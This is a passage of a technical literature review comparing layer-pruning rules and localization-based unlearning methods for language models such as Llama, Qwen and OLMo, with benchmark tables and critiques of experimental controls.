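The measured damage from removing nine layers of Llama-2-7B also depends heavily on the benchmark. The model's MMLU score barely moved, from 45.4 to 44.0, and its average over 13 benchmarks fell from 47.8 to 41.2. But its score on XSum, a test of one-sentence news summarization, fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

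### Before and after repair fine-tuning

Gromov and colleagues compared their angular-distance method with their position rule on Llama-2-70B, before and after "healing". Under the position rule without healing, accuracy on MMLU and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, fell rapidly towards chance, and the loss on ordinary text rose steeply even after small cuts.

They then fine-tuned the pruned models on at most a few hundred million tokens of web text, after which the two methods gave nearly the same results. The similarity method preserved accuracy slightly better up to the point of collapse, while the position rule perhaps delayed the collapse a little. The similarity method also had a marginally lower text-prediction loss throughout.

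Their explanation is that the layer after the cut receives vectors unlike those it received in training, and fine-tuning repairs this mismatch without teaching the model new facts. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) later found support for this in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*. They removed eight layers from Llama-3.1-8B using the Taylor score. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added throughout the network, the pruned model scored 28.6% on MMLU, close to guessing. When they instead fine-tuned the output projection and the last three remaining layers on the same instruction data, it scored 62.8%, not far below the original 67.9%. The data set had only about 13 million tokens, which is unlikely to have taught the model the contents of MMLU again, so the knowledge had probably survived the cut and LoRA had failed to restore access to it.

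Enough fine-tuning after pruning can make even a random choice of layers look good. Hinostroza and colleagues pruned Llama-3-8B for individual tasks, fine-tuned it for up to ten epochs, and rescaled accuracy so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When they removed a quarter of the layers, rescaled accuracy was 59.6 using a cosine-similarity score to choose the layers and 60.5 using their own score, which is based on measured accuracy. Removing layers at random was competitive with both.

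The differences returned when they removed half of the layers, with scores of 42.2 when layers were chosen by the accuracy score, 31.2 by cosine similarity and 20.5 at random. With three quarters removed, every method was close to useless. A comparison that removes only 25% of the layers and then fine-tunes generously therefore has little power to show that one rule is better than another. They chose the best epoch using test data, which may inflate all the scores but probably doesn't favor one method.

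### Why two studies picked different winners

Published comparisons conflict on whether reverse order works well. In a comparison without repair fine-tuning, Men and colleagues found that Block Influence beat reverse order. It also beat a rule that removes the shallowest layers first and a score based on the relative size of each layer's output. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned every pruned model and found that reverse order beat the next-best method, perplexity, by an average of 5.30 percentage points.

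Lu and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from Vicuna-7B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested each model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows where the lead came from by giving accuracy (%) on each benchmark, averaged over the four models. CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, and random guessing scores 25% on both.

| Rule | All eight tests | MMLU and CMMLU | Other six tests |
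|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 59.1 | 55.2 | 60.4 |
| Reverse order | 50.6 | 52.0 | 50.2 |
| Perplexity | 45.3 | 28.7 | 50.9 |
| Taylor | 44.2 | 38.7 | 46.1 |
| Block Influence | 42.9 | 29.5 | 47.3 |
| Random | 34.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |

The whole lead over pruning by perplexity comes from MMLU and CMMLU. On the other six tests, which mostly cover common sense and school science, pruning by perplexity is ahead by 0.7 points. This fits Men and colleagues' remark that the reverse ordering looked good on MMLU but did poorly when the outcome was perplexity. The two studies agree about MMLU, and much of their apparent conflict comes from their choice of other outcomes.

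Men and colleagues' reverse order removes the final layer first, and removing that layer alone raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 7.60 to 13.37. A position rule that spared the final layer would have been a fairer comparison. It might still have done worse than the importance scores without repair, since Gromov and colleagues' rule spares that layer and also did badly before repair.

Repair fine-tuning explains why reverse order was competitive in one study and weak in the other, but not why it won. Repair narrows the gaps between pruning rules, as it did for Llama-2-70B. Lu and colleagues found that reverse order beat the Taylor score on Llama-3.1-8B by 4.7 points after LoRA, but by only 1.1 points after a better repair method, fine-tuning the last layers.

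The position rule's advantage may be partly due to weak baselines. Vicuna-7B scored 23.9% on MMLU after Lu and colleagues used Block Influence to remove eight layers. Men and colleagues used the same method to remove nine layers from Llama-2-7B, the model from which Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned, and it still scored 44.0% without any repair. The two implementations must have picked quite different layers. Lu and colleagues computed Block Influence from ten short passages of fiction. Using fifty passages did not help on Llama-3.1-8B, so the cause may be the type of text or some detail of the implementation.

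In a separate check on Llama-3.1-8B, increasing the Taylor score's calibration set from ten passages to thirty raised average accuracy from 36% to 55%, above the 52.7% for reverse order. The main comparison reports 48% with ten passages, so the settings may not match exactly. A position rule needs no calibration set, which is a practical advantage but doesn't mean the rule contains more information about the model.

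In Lu and colleagues' figures, reverse order also loses its lead on two models when pruning increases to 50%, although they write that their result holds at that level. On Vicuna-7B, reverse order averaged 36.8% and perplexity 37.0%. On Qwen1.5-7B, reverse order averaged 33.0%, behind perplexity at 35.0% and random removal at 35.5%.

The choice of pruning rule may matter less than the choice of data for fine-tuning the pruned model. After removing the same eight layers from Llama-3.1-8B in reverse order, Lu and colleagues got an average of 59.8% by fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of general instructions, and 41.7% by fine-tuning on MMLU's own training questions. That 18-point gap is more than three times the 5.30-point lead.

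### Reasoning and generation

These comparisons have mostly used multiple-choice tests, which are forgiving because the model only has to rank a few given answers. Mathematics and summarisation require the model to produce a correct text, and small changes in which layers are pruned can have large effects on these tasks.

Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, link each token to the most similar earlier token, which gives a tree for every layer. They score layers by how much the tree changes, and layers that barely change it are candidates for removal. They compared this score with cosine similarity and with CKA (centered kernel alignment), which compares the overall pattern of similarities between tokens. They removed three or four layers from instruction-tuned models without repairing the models afterwards. The tree score shown counts changed links. GSM8K is a set of school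 mathematics problems.

| Model | Score | Layers removed | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | None | 68.4 | 70.4 |
| | Cosine similarity | 24, 25, 26, 27 | 66.8 | 43.0 |
| | Tree links | 23, 24, 25, 26 | 67.8 | 57.1 |
| | CKA | 24, 25, 26, 31 | 66.9 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | None | 74.3 | 80.4 |
| | Cosine similarity | 15, 16, 17 | 56.1 | 35.9 |
| | Tree links | 14, 15, 16 | 53.4 | 31.1 |
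| | CKA | 4, 25, 27 | 70.0 | 26.3 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the three pruned models score within about one point of each other on MMLU, but their GSM8K scores range from 5.8% to 57.1%. Removing layer 23 instead of layer 27 raised the math score by 14 points. A rule that only specifies removing late layers would not determine which of the two to remove.

On Qwen2.5-7B, CKA was the best method for MMLU and the worst for GSM8K. Two of the three layers removed using CKA were near the end of the network, while pruning with the other scores removed middle layers and damaged MMLU much more. This resembles the result for Qwen1.5-7B, where MMLU accuracy was 51.0% after pruning in reverse order and 24.6% after pruning by Block Influence. Late layers seem expendable for this kind of test even in models where similarity scores favor removing other layers. Gromov and colleagues had already found Qwen models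 unusual. Some of the models' shallow layers were highly similar to one another, and MMLU accuracy collapsed after only 20% of layers were removed, compared with about 35% for Mistral-7B.

Men and colleagues suggest that pruning hurts generation because errors accumulate from token to token. Gromov and colleagues' experiments suggest this is not the main cause. When a pruned Llama-2-70B had to write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy changed little over a wide range of cuts. Any amount of pruning hurt performance on two reasoning tasks, GSM8K and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Gromov and colleagues therefore concluded that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge.

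Hinostroza and colleagues think that this conclusion depends partly on the importance score used. They repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B, ranking layers by how much accuracy on each task's training questions fell when a layer was removed. With this ranking, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% after they removed 22% of the layers, and GSM8K accuracy fell only slightly after they removed two. Some layers that cosine similarity does not identify as removable are apparently unnecessary for these tasks.

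### Newer scores

Cosine similarity can badly mispredict the damage from removing a layer. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that, for any data set, a transformer can exist in which removing the layer with the lowest cosine-based score takes accuracy from perfect to zero. Suppose that a layer receives the vector (100, 1) and returns (100, −1). The cosine similarity is 0.9998, so the layer seems to do nothing. But if later layers use only the sign of the second coordinate, removing this layer reverses the answer. Other layers can get high scores by making large changes to coordinates that later layers don't use.

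Something similar happens in real models. Layer 16 of OLMo looks unimportant by cosine similarity, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten data sets. Hinostroza and colleagues also measured the correlation between a layer's input-output similarity and the change in accuracy after its removal. Leaving out the first and last two layers, they found correlations of −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. Much of the cosine score's apparent success comes from identifying the layers at the two ends, which a position rule protects without any measurement.

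Their replacement, measured accuracy after removal, did much better on Llama-3-8B without repair. With a quarter of the model removed, it averaged 65.0% over eight benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for cosine similarity, 56.1% for Taylor and 47.1% for perplexity. The unpruned model scored 70.0%. These figures used a calibration set with training questions from all eight benchmarks. Calibrating on C4, a collection of web text, lowered its average to 50.2%, well below cosine similarity.

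This score is barely a predictor. It is calculated by removing one layer at a time and measuring the outcome, and the results are then used to choose which larger group of layers to remove. Its success shows that trial removals are informative, but it doesn't show that anyone understands the layers.

Trial removals also have to account for interactions, since removing one layer can make another more or less important. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* compares two methods that judge layers by how much removing them harms text prediction. With 12 layers removed from Llama-2-7B, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 58 using SLEB, which reassesses the remaining layers after each removal, and 305 using Shortened-LLaMA, which scores the layers only once. Repeated scoring does not always help, though. When Lu and colleagues removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B one at a time by the Taylor score, fine-tuning the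 last layers after each step, average accuracy dropped from 57.0% to 37.5%. They suspect that the repeated training made the model forget.

*SimDiff* (2026) combines similarity with two measures of how much a layer changes its input, one of which is sensitive to rare but large corrections. It kept more than 91% of Llama-2-7B's performance after removing a quarter of the model. Men and colleagues kept 86% after removing slightly more, but they used a different set of benchmarks.

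Neither Sakajo and colleagues nor Hinostroza and colleagues include bare position rules in their main comparisons. Their results show that some scores are better than others and that cosine similarity is a weak baseline. They leave open whether a new score beats "drop the deepest layers and keep the final one" after equal repair, which is the comparison someone shrinking a model would need.

### Width, block type and the share taken from each layer

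Men and colleagues concluded that models have more redundancy in depth than in width. When they removed about 27% of Llama-2-7B without fine-tuning it afterward, dropping the layers with the lowest Block Influence scores kept 86% of average performance. LLM-Pruner, which removes groups of connected weights according to gradients, kept 73%, and SliceGPT, which shrinks the residual stream and the matrices that use it, kept 69%. However, LLM-Pruner normally includes fine-tuning, which Men and colleagues left out so that they could compare the methods on equal terms.

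The ranking has not held in every test. In Hinostroza and colleagues' task-specific tests on Llama-3-8B, SliceGPT, which cuts width, averaged 61.8% and cosine-based layer removal averaged 59.5%. With one calibration set for all tasks, SliceGPT fell to 58.5% and layer removal rose to 60.1%, reversing the order. This reversal would not follow from a general rule that depth is safer to cut than width.

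The type of block removed matters much more than the choice between similarity scores, at least for Mistral on MMLU. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites experiments in which Mistral's MMLU accuracy stayed above 60% after the removal of up to 12 attention blocks but fell below 30% after the removal of only four MLP blocks. A rule of removing attention blocks before MLP blocks is as simple as a depth rule.

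Within a layer, a width-pruning method produces a mask, a list of weights to keep or delete. Shuffling the mask tests whether it matters which weights are kept. If a method keeps 300 of 1,000 weights in one layer and 50 of 1,000 in another, the shuffled version keeps the same number in each layer but picks the weights at random. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to methods that prune image classifiers before training. Shuffling left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Su and colleagues found much the same in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020). They then used a simple formula to set the proportion of weights kept in each layer and chose the weights at random.

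For those methods, the useful information was the share of weights removed from each layer, which is a structural quantity. This finding does not carry over directly to the language models discussed here, which researchers prune after training. Frankle and colleagues report that shuffling hurts masks made from trained networks, where individual weights have acquired different roles. The result on random layer removal in Llama-3-8B is loosely similar, but it concerns whole layers, and the choice of layers became unimportant only after long fine-tuning.

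### Depth and width across different models

Structural facts also predict benchmark scores across models, but this is a different kind of evidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (*From Parameters to Performance*, 2025) collected the configurations of about 160,000 open models, about 6,000 of which had benchmark results. They predicted the results from features such as size, number of layers, width and release date. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached an R² ranging from 58% on TruthfulQA to 81% on MMLU. Linear regression reached 32% to 54%.

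Model size and release date were the most important features. Release date is a proxy for better training methods and more data. Typical training sets grew from about one trillion to fifteen trillion tokens over the period. Predicting each model's score from its nearest neighbours in the data set gave an R² of 77% on MMLU, almost as good as the random forest. Many of the models are variants of a few base models, so some of this accuracy may come from predicting models from other variants of the same base model.

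When Wang and colleagues looked only at structural features, the number of layers mattered most for common-sense and science reasoning, while the width of the MLP blocks mattered more for GSM8K and MMLU. Yet in the pruning experiments, GSM8K scores were among the first to fall when layers were removed. The two findings are compatible because a model trained with few layers can learn to do arithmetic with them, whereas pruning removes layers that the rest of the model had learned to rely on. Regressions across models therefore cannot replace interventions on a single model.

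### Mechanistic evidence in pruning

Block Influence, perplexity and the Taylor score all did worse than reverse order, but they are measured-importance scores, so these results are little evidence about whether knowing a mechanism would help. This is true although Wang and colleagues describe their use of Block Influence as mechanistic interpretability, and Hinostroza and colleagues discuss cosine similarity as a standard tool of that field.

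Men and colleagues came closest to a mechanistic forecast when they investigated why the final layer is so important even though its neighbours are expendable. Removing only that layer's attention block raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 7.60 to 7.65, but removing only its MLP block raised it to 12.35. They inferred that this MLP block works as part of the output classifier, helping to convert the vector into a choice of token.

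If so, a model that doesn't have to choose tokens should be able to do without its final layer. Thennal D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, tested models that turn text into a single vector for search or classification. They removed the last layers, including the final one, and then trained the models for 1,000 steps to give similar texts similar vectors. Removing up to 30% of the layers had a negligible effect. For their best model, removing about 80% lowered the benchmark score only from 64.9 to 59.8. The position rule needs an exception for the final layer when a model has to choose tokens but not when it produces a vector, and a rough idea of what that layer does is enough to predict this difference.

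This method also uses a measured score, but to decide how many layers to remove, while position determines which ones. It computes the training loss from each layer's output before any fine-tuning and picks the low points in the first and second halves of the network as places to cut. The lighter cut removed 21% of the parameters on average and reduced performance by 0.3 points, while the heavier one removed 74% and reduced it by 5.1.

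None of these contests includes pruning guided by a circuit. A fair test would identify the components a model uses for a task, then prune one copy of the model by removing layers or heads outside that set and another by removing the same number according to a position rule. Both copies would then get the same repair. Mathematics would be a good domain for this test. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for arithmetic should show, before any pruning, why layer 27 is worth keeping and layer 23 is not.

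## Controlled experiments on unlearning

Researchers can teach a model new information while letting only chosen weights change, so they know where the model stores it, which is hard to establish for ordinary facts. They can then compare unlearning the information in those weights with unlearning it in others. If unlearning works no better in the weights that store the information, a faulty localization method cannot be the reason.

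Whether localization helps to predict the outcome of unlearning may depend on when researchers measure that outcome. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning, distinguishes methods that try to remove knowledge from methods that only suppress it in the model's answers. Suppression may be enough for immediate forgetting but not for preventing relearning, so localization could help to predict one of these outcomes but not the other.

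### Localization methods against random selections

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) started with existing localization methods. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. A tenth of the questions formed the forget set and the rest the retain set.

The methods had to choose among value vectors, which are the rows of the second weight matrix in an MLP block. The block's output is a weighted sum of them:

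MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The vectors v are weights, so they are fixed, while the coefficients m depend on the input. If a block stores facts, this suggests that each fact is stored in the vectors whose coefficients are large when the model recalls it.

Activations ranks each vector by its coefficient times its length. MemFlex selects vectors whose gradients on the forget set are large and point in a different direction from their gradients on the retain set. WAGLE estimates how much each vector contributes to forgetting and subtracts a penalty for interference with the retain set. All three are measured-importance scores, although the reasoning behind Activations comes from research on how MLP blocks store facts.

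Lee and colleagues updated only the top 10% of vectors under each score and compared the results with those from updating a random 10%. They used NPO (negative preference optimization) as the unlearning objective, which lowers the probability of the old answers relative to the original model.

Unlearning methods are hard to compare because most of them can forget more by damaging the rest of the model. One may look better only because somebody trained it for longer. Lee and colleagues therefore used two measures of the trade-off between forgetting and retention. The first starts from extraction strength:

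extraction strength = 1 − (answer tokens supplied / tokens in the answer)

Extraction strength is the largest fraction of an answer that the model can complete correctly when given the tokens before it. If the model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer, the extraction strength is 0.7. Retention is the average extraction strength on the retain set, and forgetting is 1 minus the average on the forget set. Blending the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5% gave a series of models ranging from no unlearning to almost complete forgetting. AUES is the area under the curve of retention plotted against forgetting for this series. It is larger when the model retains more for the same amount of forgetting.

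The second measure, MU95, compares methods by their TOFU forget quality at the point on that path where the model's general utility has dropped to 95% of its starting value. Forget quality statistically compares the model with one that never saw the forget set. The values are negative, and closer to zero is better. Before unlearning, forget quality was −20.37 for Llama and −21.10 for OLMo.

| Vectors updated | Llama, AUES | Llama, MU95 | OLMo, AUES | OLMo, MU95 |
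|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random selection scored best in every column, but some of the gaps are too small to mean much. On Llama, WAGLE's AUES is within one standard deviation of the random average (0.005, over three random selections). On OLMo, the AUES gaps are at least 0.04, while the random selections differed from each other by only about 0.001.

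Activations and WAGLE probably selected vectors with more influence on the forgotten answers than random selection did. Lee and colleagues set each learning rate so that the model would forget almost everything, and random selection required a rate six times as high as those two scores did. But changing the more influential vectors also damaged the retained answers, and the trade-off between forgetting and retention did not improve.

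Lee and colleagues ran three further checks with WAGLE on Llama. WAGLE's AUES was 0.005 better than the random control's when they updated 5% of the vectors and again when they switched to another objective, but 0.004 worse in the third check. Its MU95 was worse in all three. The third check followed WAGLE's original procedure, which updates 80% of all individual weights. A random selection that large shares about four fifths of its weights with WAGLE's selection, so this check could hardly have shown a big difference.

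### Unlearning where the knowledge is

These failures might only mean that the three scores misidentify where the knowledge is stored. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues trained the knowledge into a known set of parameters. They first fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the retain set. The resulting model was not trained on the forget set, so it is the model that perfect unlearning should recover. They then picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained the model on the forget set, updating only those vectors.

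The experiment compared two ways of unlearning the forget set. The "oracle" updated the vectors that held the planted knowledge, and the control updated a different random 10% of the vectors, with no overlap. The experiment repeated this comparison with four objectives: a weighted form of gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set; NPO; DPO, which trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know"; and RMU, which pushes the model's internal vectors towards a fixed random direction.

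The 16 comparisons between the oracle and a random region covered two models, four objectives and two measures, each averaged over five runs. The oracle had the better average in nine comparisons and the random region in seven, with p-values from 0.31 to 0.72. These p-values don't establish that the regions are equivalent, because a small effect could go undetected in five runs. However, the average AUES never differed by more than 0.007, and the differences went in both directions. The choice of objective made a far larger difference. On Llama, the oracle's AUES was 0.492 with DPO and 0.619 with NPO.

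Repeating the experiment with synthetic personal records gave much the same result, with an AUES of 0.482 for the oracle and 0.473 for the random region (p = 0.44).

This result is stronger than the one Hase and colleagues obtained for editing, because here the location is known rather than estimated. One possible explanation is that an MLP block adds up the contributions of its vectors, so a change in one vector can cancel the contribution of another. For example, if the planted vectors add 3 to the score of a forgotten answer, unlearning can reach the same final score either by reducing that contribution to zero or by changing other vectors that are active on the same question until they contribute −3.

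Another experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained each region to reproduce, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set. Updating the random vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as updating the planted ones.

If cancellation occurs, the planted vectors still contain the answer after unlearning in the random region, and further training that disturbs the −3 could bring it back. Lee and colleagues did not test relearning, so their experiment does not show whether it differs between the two regions.

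### Personal data in masked weights

Boglioni and colleagues tested this by training two models, a 1B OLMo-2 and a 7B OLMo-3, on the details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights. None of this text could change the embeddings, the normalization layers or the last two transformer layers. Ordinary text, mixed into the same training run, could change every weight. Each group's share could not be much smaller, because with 1% or 2% the models did not memorize enough of the details to be useful.

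Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set, so the knowledge to be forgotten was in a known 15% of the eligible weights and the knowledge to be kept was in a different 15%.

Since the location is known, one can check whether an unlearning method changes the right weights. Boglioni and colleagues scored every weight by how it changed during unlearning, then measured how well the scores distinguished weights inside the forget mask from weights outside it. They call this measure localization precision. It is an AUROC, so 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance. They tried several scores, such as the size of the change and whether it reversed the change made during planting, and reported the most favourable one for each method.

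They compared three existing methods with an oracle. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, can update the whole model. MemFlex restricts updates to parts of the model selected using gradients, and AlphaEdit rewrites MLP weights in a few layers. The oracle uses Gradient Difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, but it can change only weights inside the forget mask. The table shows results for email addresses on the 1B model. The middle columns give the share of answer tokens that the model still got right.

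| Method | Forget set (%) | Retain set (%) | Localization precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 |

The oracle's precision is high because it could change only the planted weights. SimNPO's 0.515 is more interesting, because SimNPO made the model forget most of the addresses while changing planted weights barely more than others. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that a model can forget without changes concentrated where the knowledge is.

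On the 7B model, however, SimNPO lowered MMLU accuracy by 25 to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of data, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5 points. The oracle was not always the best at forgetting. For phone numbers on the 1B model, it left 6.3% of the tokens correct, compared with 1.5% for MemFlex and 1.7% for SimNPO.

To test relearning, Boglioni and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and counted how many of 100 forgotten profiles leaked. With email addresses, the AlphaEdit and MemFlex models leaked large parts of the forget set. The SimNPO model leaked less, and the oracle leaked least.

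The pattern did not hold for every type of data. SimNPO and the oracle were equally resistant for the numerical fields, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the 7B model. SimNPO's localization precision was at most 0.516 for phone and licence numbers, so changing the right weights was not necessary for resisting this test. SimNPO and the oracle also tended to leak the same people's details, which suggests that some profiles are hard to forget regardless of which weights are changed.

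### Reconciling the two experiments

The two studies seem to disagree about whether it helps to know where knowledge is, but they made different comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared an oracle with a random region of the same size, under the same objective, and measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention. Boglioni and colleagues compared an oracle with other methods and also measured relearning. Cancellation could explain both results, since a model that only cancels an answer would pass a test of forgetting and retention but might fail a test of relearning.

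But the second study does not establish that the location of the weights made its oracle robust, because the oracle also differed from SimNPO in its objective and in how many weights it could change. A method limited to 15% of the weights may do less damage than one that can change all of them, even if the 15% are chosen at random.

Neither the main results nor the appendices test a random mask of the same size with the same Gradient Difference objective and relearning test. They also lack Gradient Difference with no mask, which would show how much of the benefit comes from the objective. If the random mask leaked as little as the oracle, the oracle's robustness would not depend on its location. If the random mask produced equal forgetting at first but leaked far more after relearning, localization would predict lasting but not immediate forgetting. Lee and colleagues' design could answer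 the same question, since it already has matched regions and needs only a round of further training at the end.

The studies also differ in a way that favours the oracle in the second. Lee and colleagues trained the whole model on the retain set before planting anything, so their planted vectors already carried some retained knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues kept the two kinds of knowledge in separate masks, so their oracle could not touch the weights set aside for the retained profiles, while a random mask would hit some of them. Both designs are artificial, and it is not clear which is closer to an ordinary model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* found that broadly this kind of separation reduces side effects, so the design choice could matter a good deal.

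### Updating the layers that look up facts

In ordinary models, nobody knows where the knowledge to be unlearned is located, so researchers can only compare the results of intervening at different guessed locations. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (ICML 2025) makes the best case for guessing the location from the model's mechanism. It argues that localization methods have often looked for the wrong part of the mechanism.

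The paper describes much the same two stages as the ROME study. Early MLP blocks look up facts about the subject, and later components extract the fact needed for the answer. Causal tracing measures effects on the final answer, so it can favour components in the extraction stage. Editing those components may block the answer to one kind of question but leave the fact in the residual stream, where a differently worded question can still retrieve it.

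The researchers tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. They then fine-tuned only the MLP blocks in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, and compared the results with those from updating other parts of the model.

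The table gives accuracy after unlearning the sport of every basketball player. The multiple-choice column uses a question format that did not appear in the unlearning data. Attribution patching is a fast approximation of causal tracing.

| Weights updated | Basketball, original format (%) | Basketball, multiple choice (%) | Other athletes (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
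| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

The attribution patching row matches what the two-stage account predicts. The model got every basketball question wrong in the original format but answered 77% correctly when the questions were multiple-choice. Updating the lookup blocks removed the knowledge in both formats.

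The advantage over updating the whole model is smaller, at 8.6 percentage points on multiple choice and 1.8 on MMLU. The researchers tuned learning rates for causal tracing, fact lookup and the whole model, but gave the random components the rate chosen for causal tracing. This makes the random components a weaker control, because an unsuitable rate may partly explain why updating them caused almost no forgetting.

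The advantage was larger for editing. When the researchers assigned wrong sports to 16 or 64 athletes, only the fact-lookup edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, beating the other main localizations by more than 40 points. Fact lookup was also more robust in a separate comparison that held the number of changed weights constant, so the size of the edit does not explain the result.

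In the relearning experiment, the edited models were retrained on the true sports of half the athletes and tested on the other half. As much as 63% of the forgotten information returned after causal-tracing edits, compared with about 20% after fact-lookup edits. Fact-lookup edits also did better than editing the whole model, all MLPs, random components or random MLPs, but the appendix describes these four baselines as competitive. The relearning result is therefore good evidence against causal tracing, but weak evidence that fact lookup is better than choosing components at random.

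It also rests on a single task. When the researchers had changed the sport of every player in one sport, retraining on half of the players brought back the original answer for all the others, as expected, since they all share the same answer. On CounterFact, no localization regained more than 7%, which left little to compare.

After causal-tracing or attribution-patching edits, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from early layers. They could do so much less often after fact-lookup edits. Part of this difference is automatic, because editing a late layer cannot change activations in earlier ones. In Gemma-2-9B, updating the whole model, all MLPs or random MLPs reduced probe accuracy nearly as much as fact-lookup edits did.

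These results are compatible with Lee and colleagues' null result. The three scores they tested rank vectors by activations or gradients and do not distinguish lookup from extraction. Their planted vectors were scattered at random across the network, so the planted knowledge had no separate lookup stage to target. Lee and colleagues also did not test a new question format or relearning, where the fact-lookup edits most clearly outperformed causal tracing.

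### Hazardous knowledge and the size of the intervention

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tried to remove hazardous knowledge about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry from Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions, as a proxy measure of this knowledge.

Their localization method is related to causal tracing but swaps activations in both directions. They pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic, then exchange the two prompts' activations at one component. If the harmless activation lowers the model's margin for the correct answer to the hazardous question, the component is to some degree necessary. If the hazardous activation raises that margin in the harmless prompt, the component is to some degree sufficient. The component's score is the sum of the two effects. They score whole layers first,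 keep the top 20%, and repeat the procedure for the blocks and weight matrices inside them. By default, they then allow changes to only 1% of the weights in the selected matrices.

Within those matrices, the method removes directions that distinguish hazardous from harmless prompts, except where they overlap with directions used for ordinary text. It then runs a short round of further unlearning, again avoiding changes that would affect ordinary text.

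On Qwen3-8B, average WMDP accuracy fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its general performance. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered accuracy to a similar 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. As with the planted personal data, the two approaches differ in method as well as location.

To isolate the effect of location, Das and Roy also applied the same intervention to random sets of modules, each the same size as the localized set. At small and intermediate sizes, intervening on the localized modules generally reduced WMDP accuracy much more. The gap narrowed as the sets grew, and for several combinations of model and subject it became hard to see.

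A localizer's relative advantage over random selection inevitably shrinks once the selections are large enough. Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 modules matter for a subject. If a perfect localizer picks five modules, all five matter, while a random choice of five includes one that matters on average. If both pick 50, the localizer finds all 20 and the random choice finds ten on average. Comparing large selections can therefore hide useful information about location. This is relevant to Lee and colleagues' first experiment, where a random 10% of the value vectors was tens of thousands of vectors across every layer. Their planted test is less open to this objection because its random region contained none of the planted vectors.

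The two studies also used different outcomes. Das and Roy's random comparison measures how far hazardous accuracy falls, but not what else the model loses. Lee and colleagues' localizers may also have been good at removing the targeted knowledge, judging by the low learning rates they needed. The advantage disappeared when Lee and colleagues also counted retained knowledge.

In another test, Das and Roy replaced the localized modules with a non-specific set and kept the rest of the method and the size of the intervention the same. On all three models, this worsened the trade-off between forgetting and general performance more than removing any other part of the method did. The result favours localization on the same kind of outcome for which Lee and colleagues found no benefit. The difference may come from the type of knowledge, since hazardous biology learned in ordinary training may not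 be spread through the model in the same way as facts planted at random.

Even here, somewhat different selections of modules seem to work about equally well. Repeated localization runs produced sets with an overlap of only 0.65 to 0.74 (shared modules divided by all modules in either set), yet average WMDP accuracy after unlearning had a standard deviation of just 0.7 points between runs.

Das and Roy tested relearning by retraining the unlearned models on questions about the same subject. For biology, Qwen3-8B originally scored 64.8%. Early in retraining, it scored 44.5% after their method and 61.0% after gradient ascent on the whole model. By the end, the scores were 58.4% and 64.5%, so their method slowed relearning but didn't prevent it. They compared relearning only with gradient ascent, Gradient Difference and a method that alters internal representations. This test also lacks the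 random-module control, so the slower relearning could come from where their method changed the model or from the kind of change it made.

### One layer chosen by its gradients

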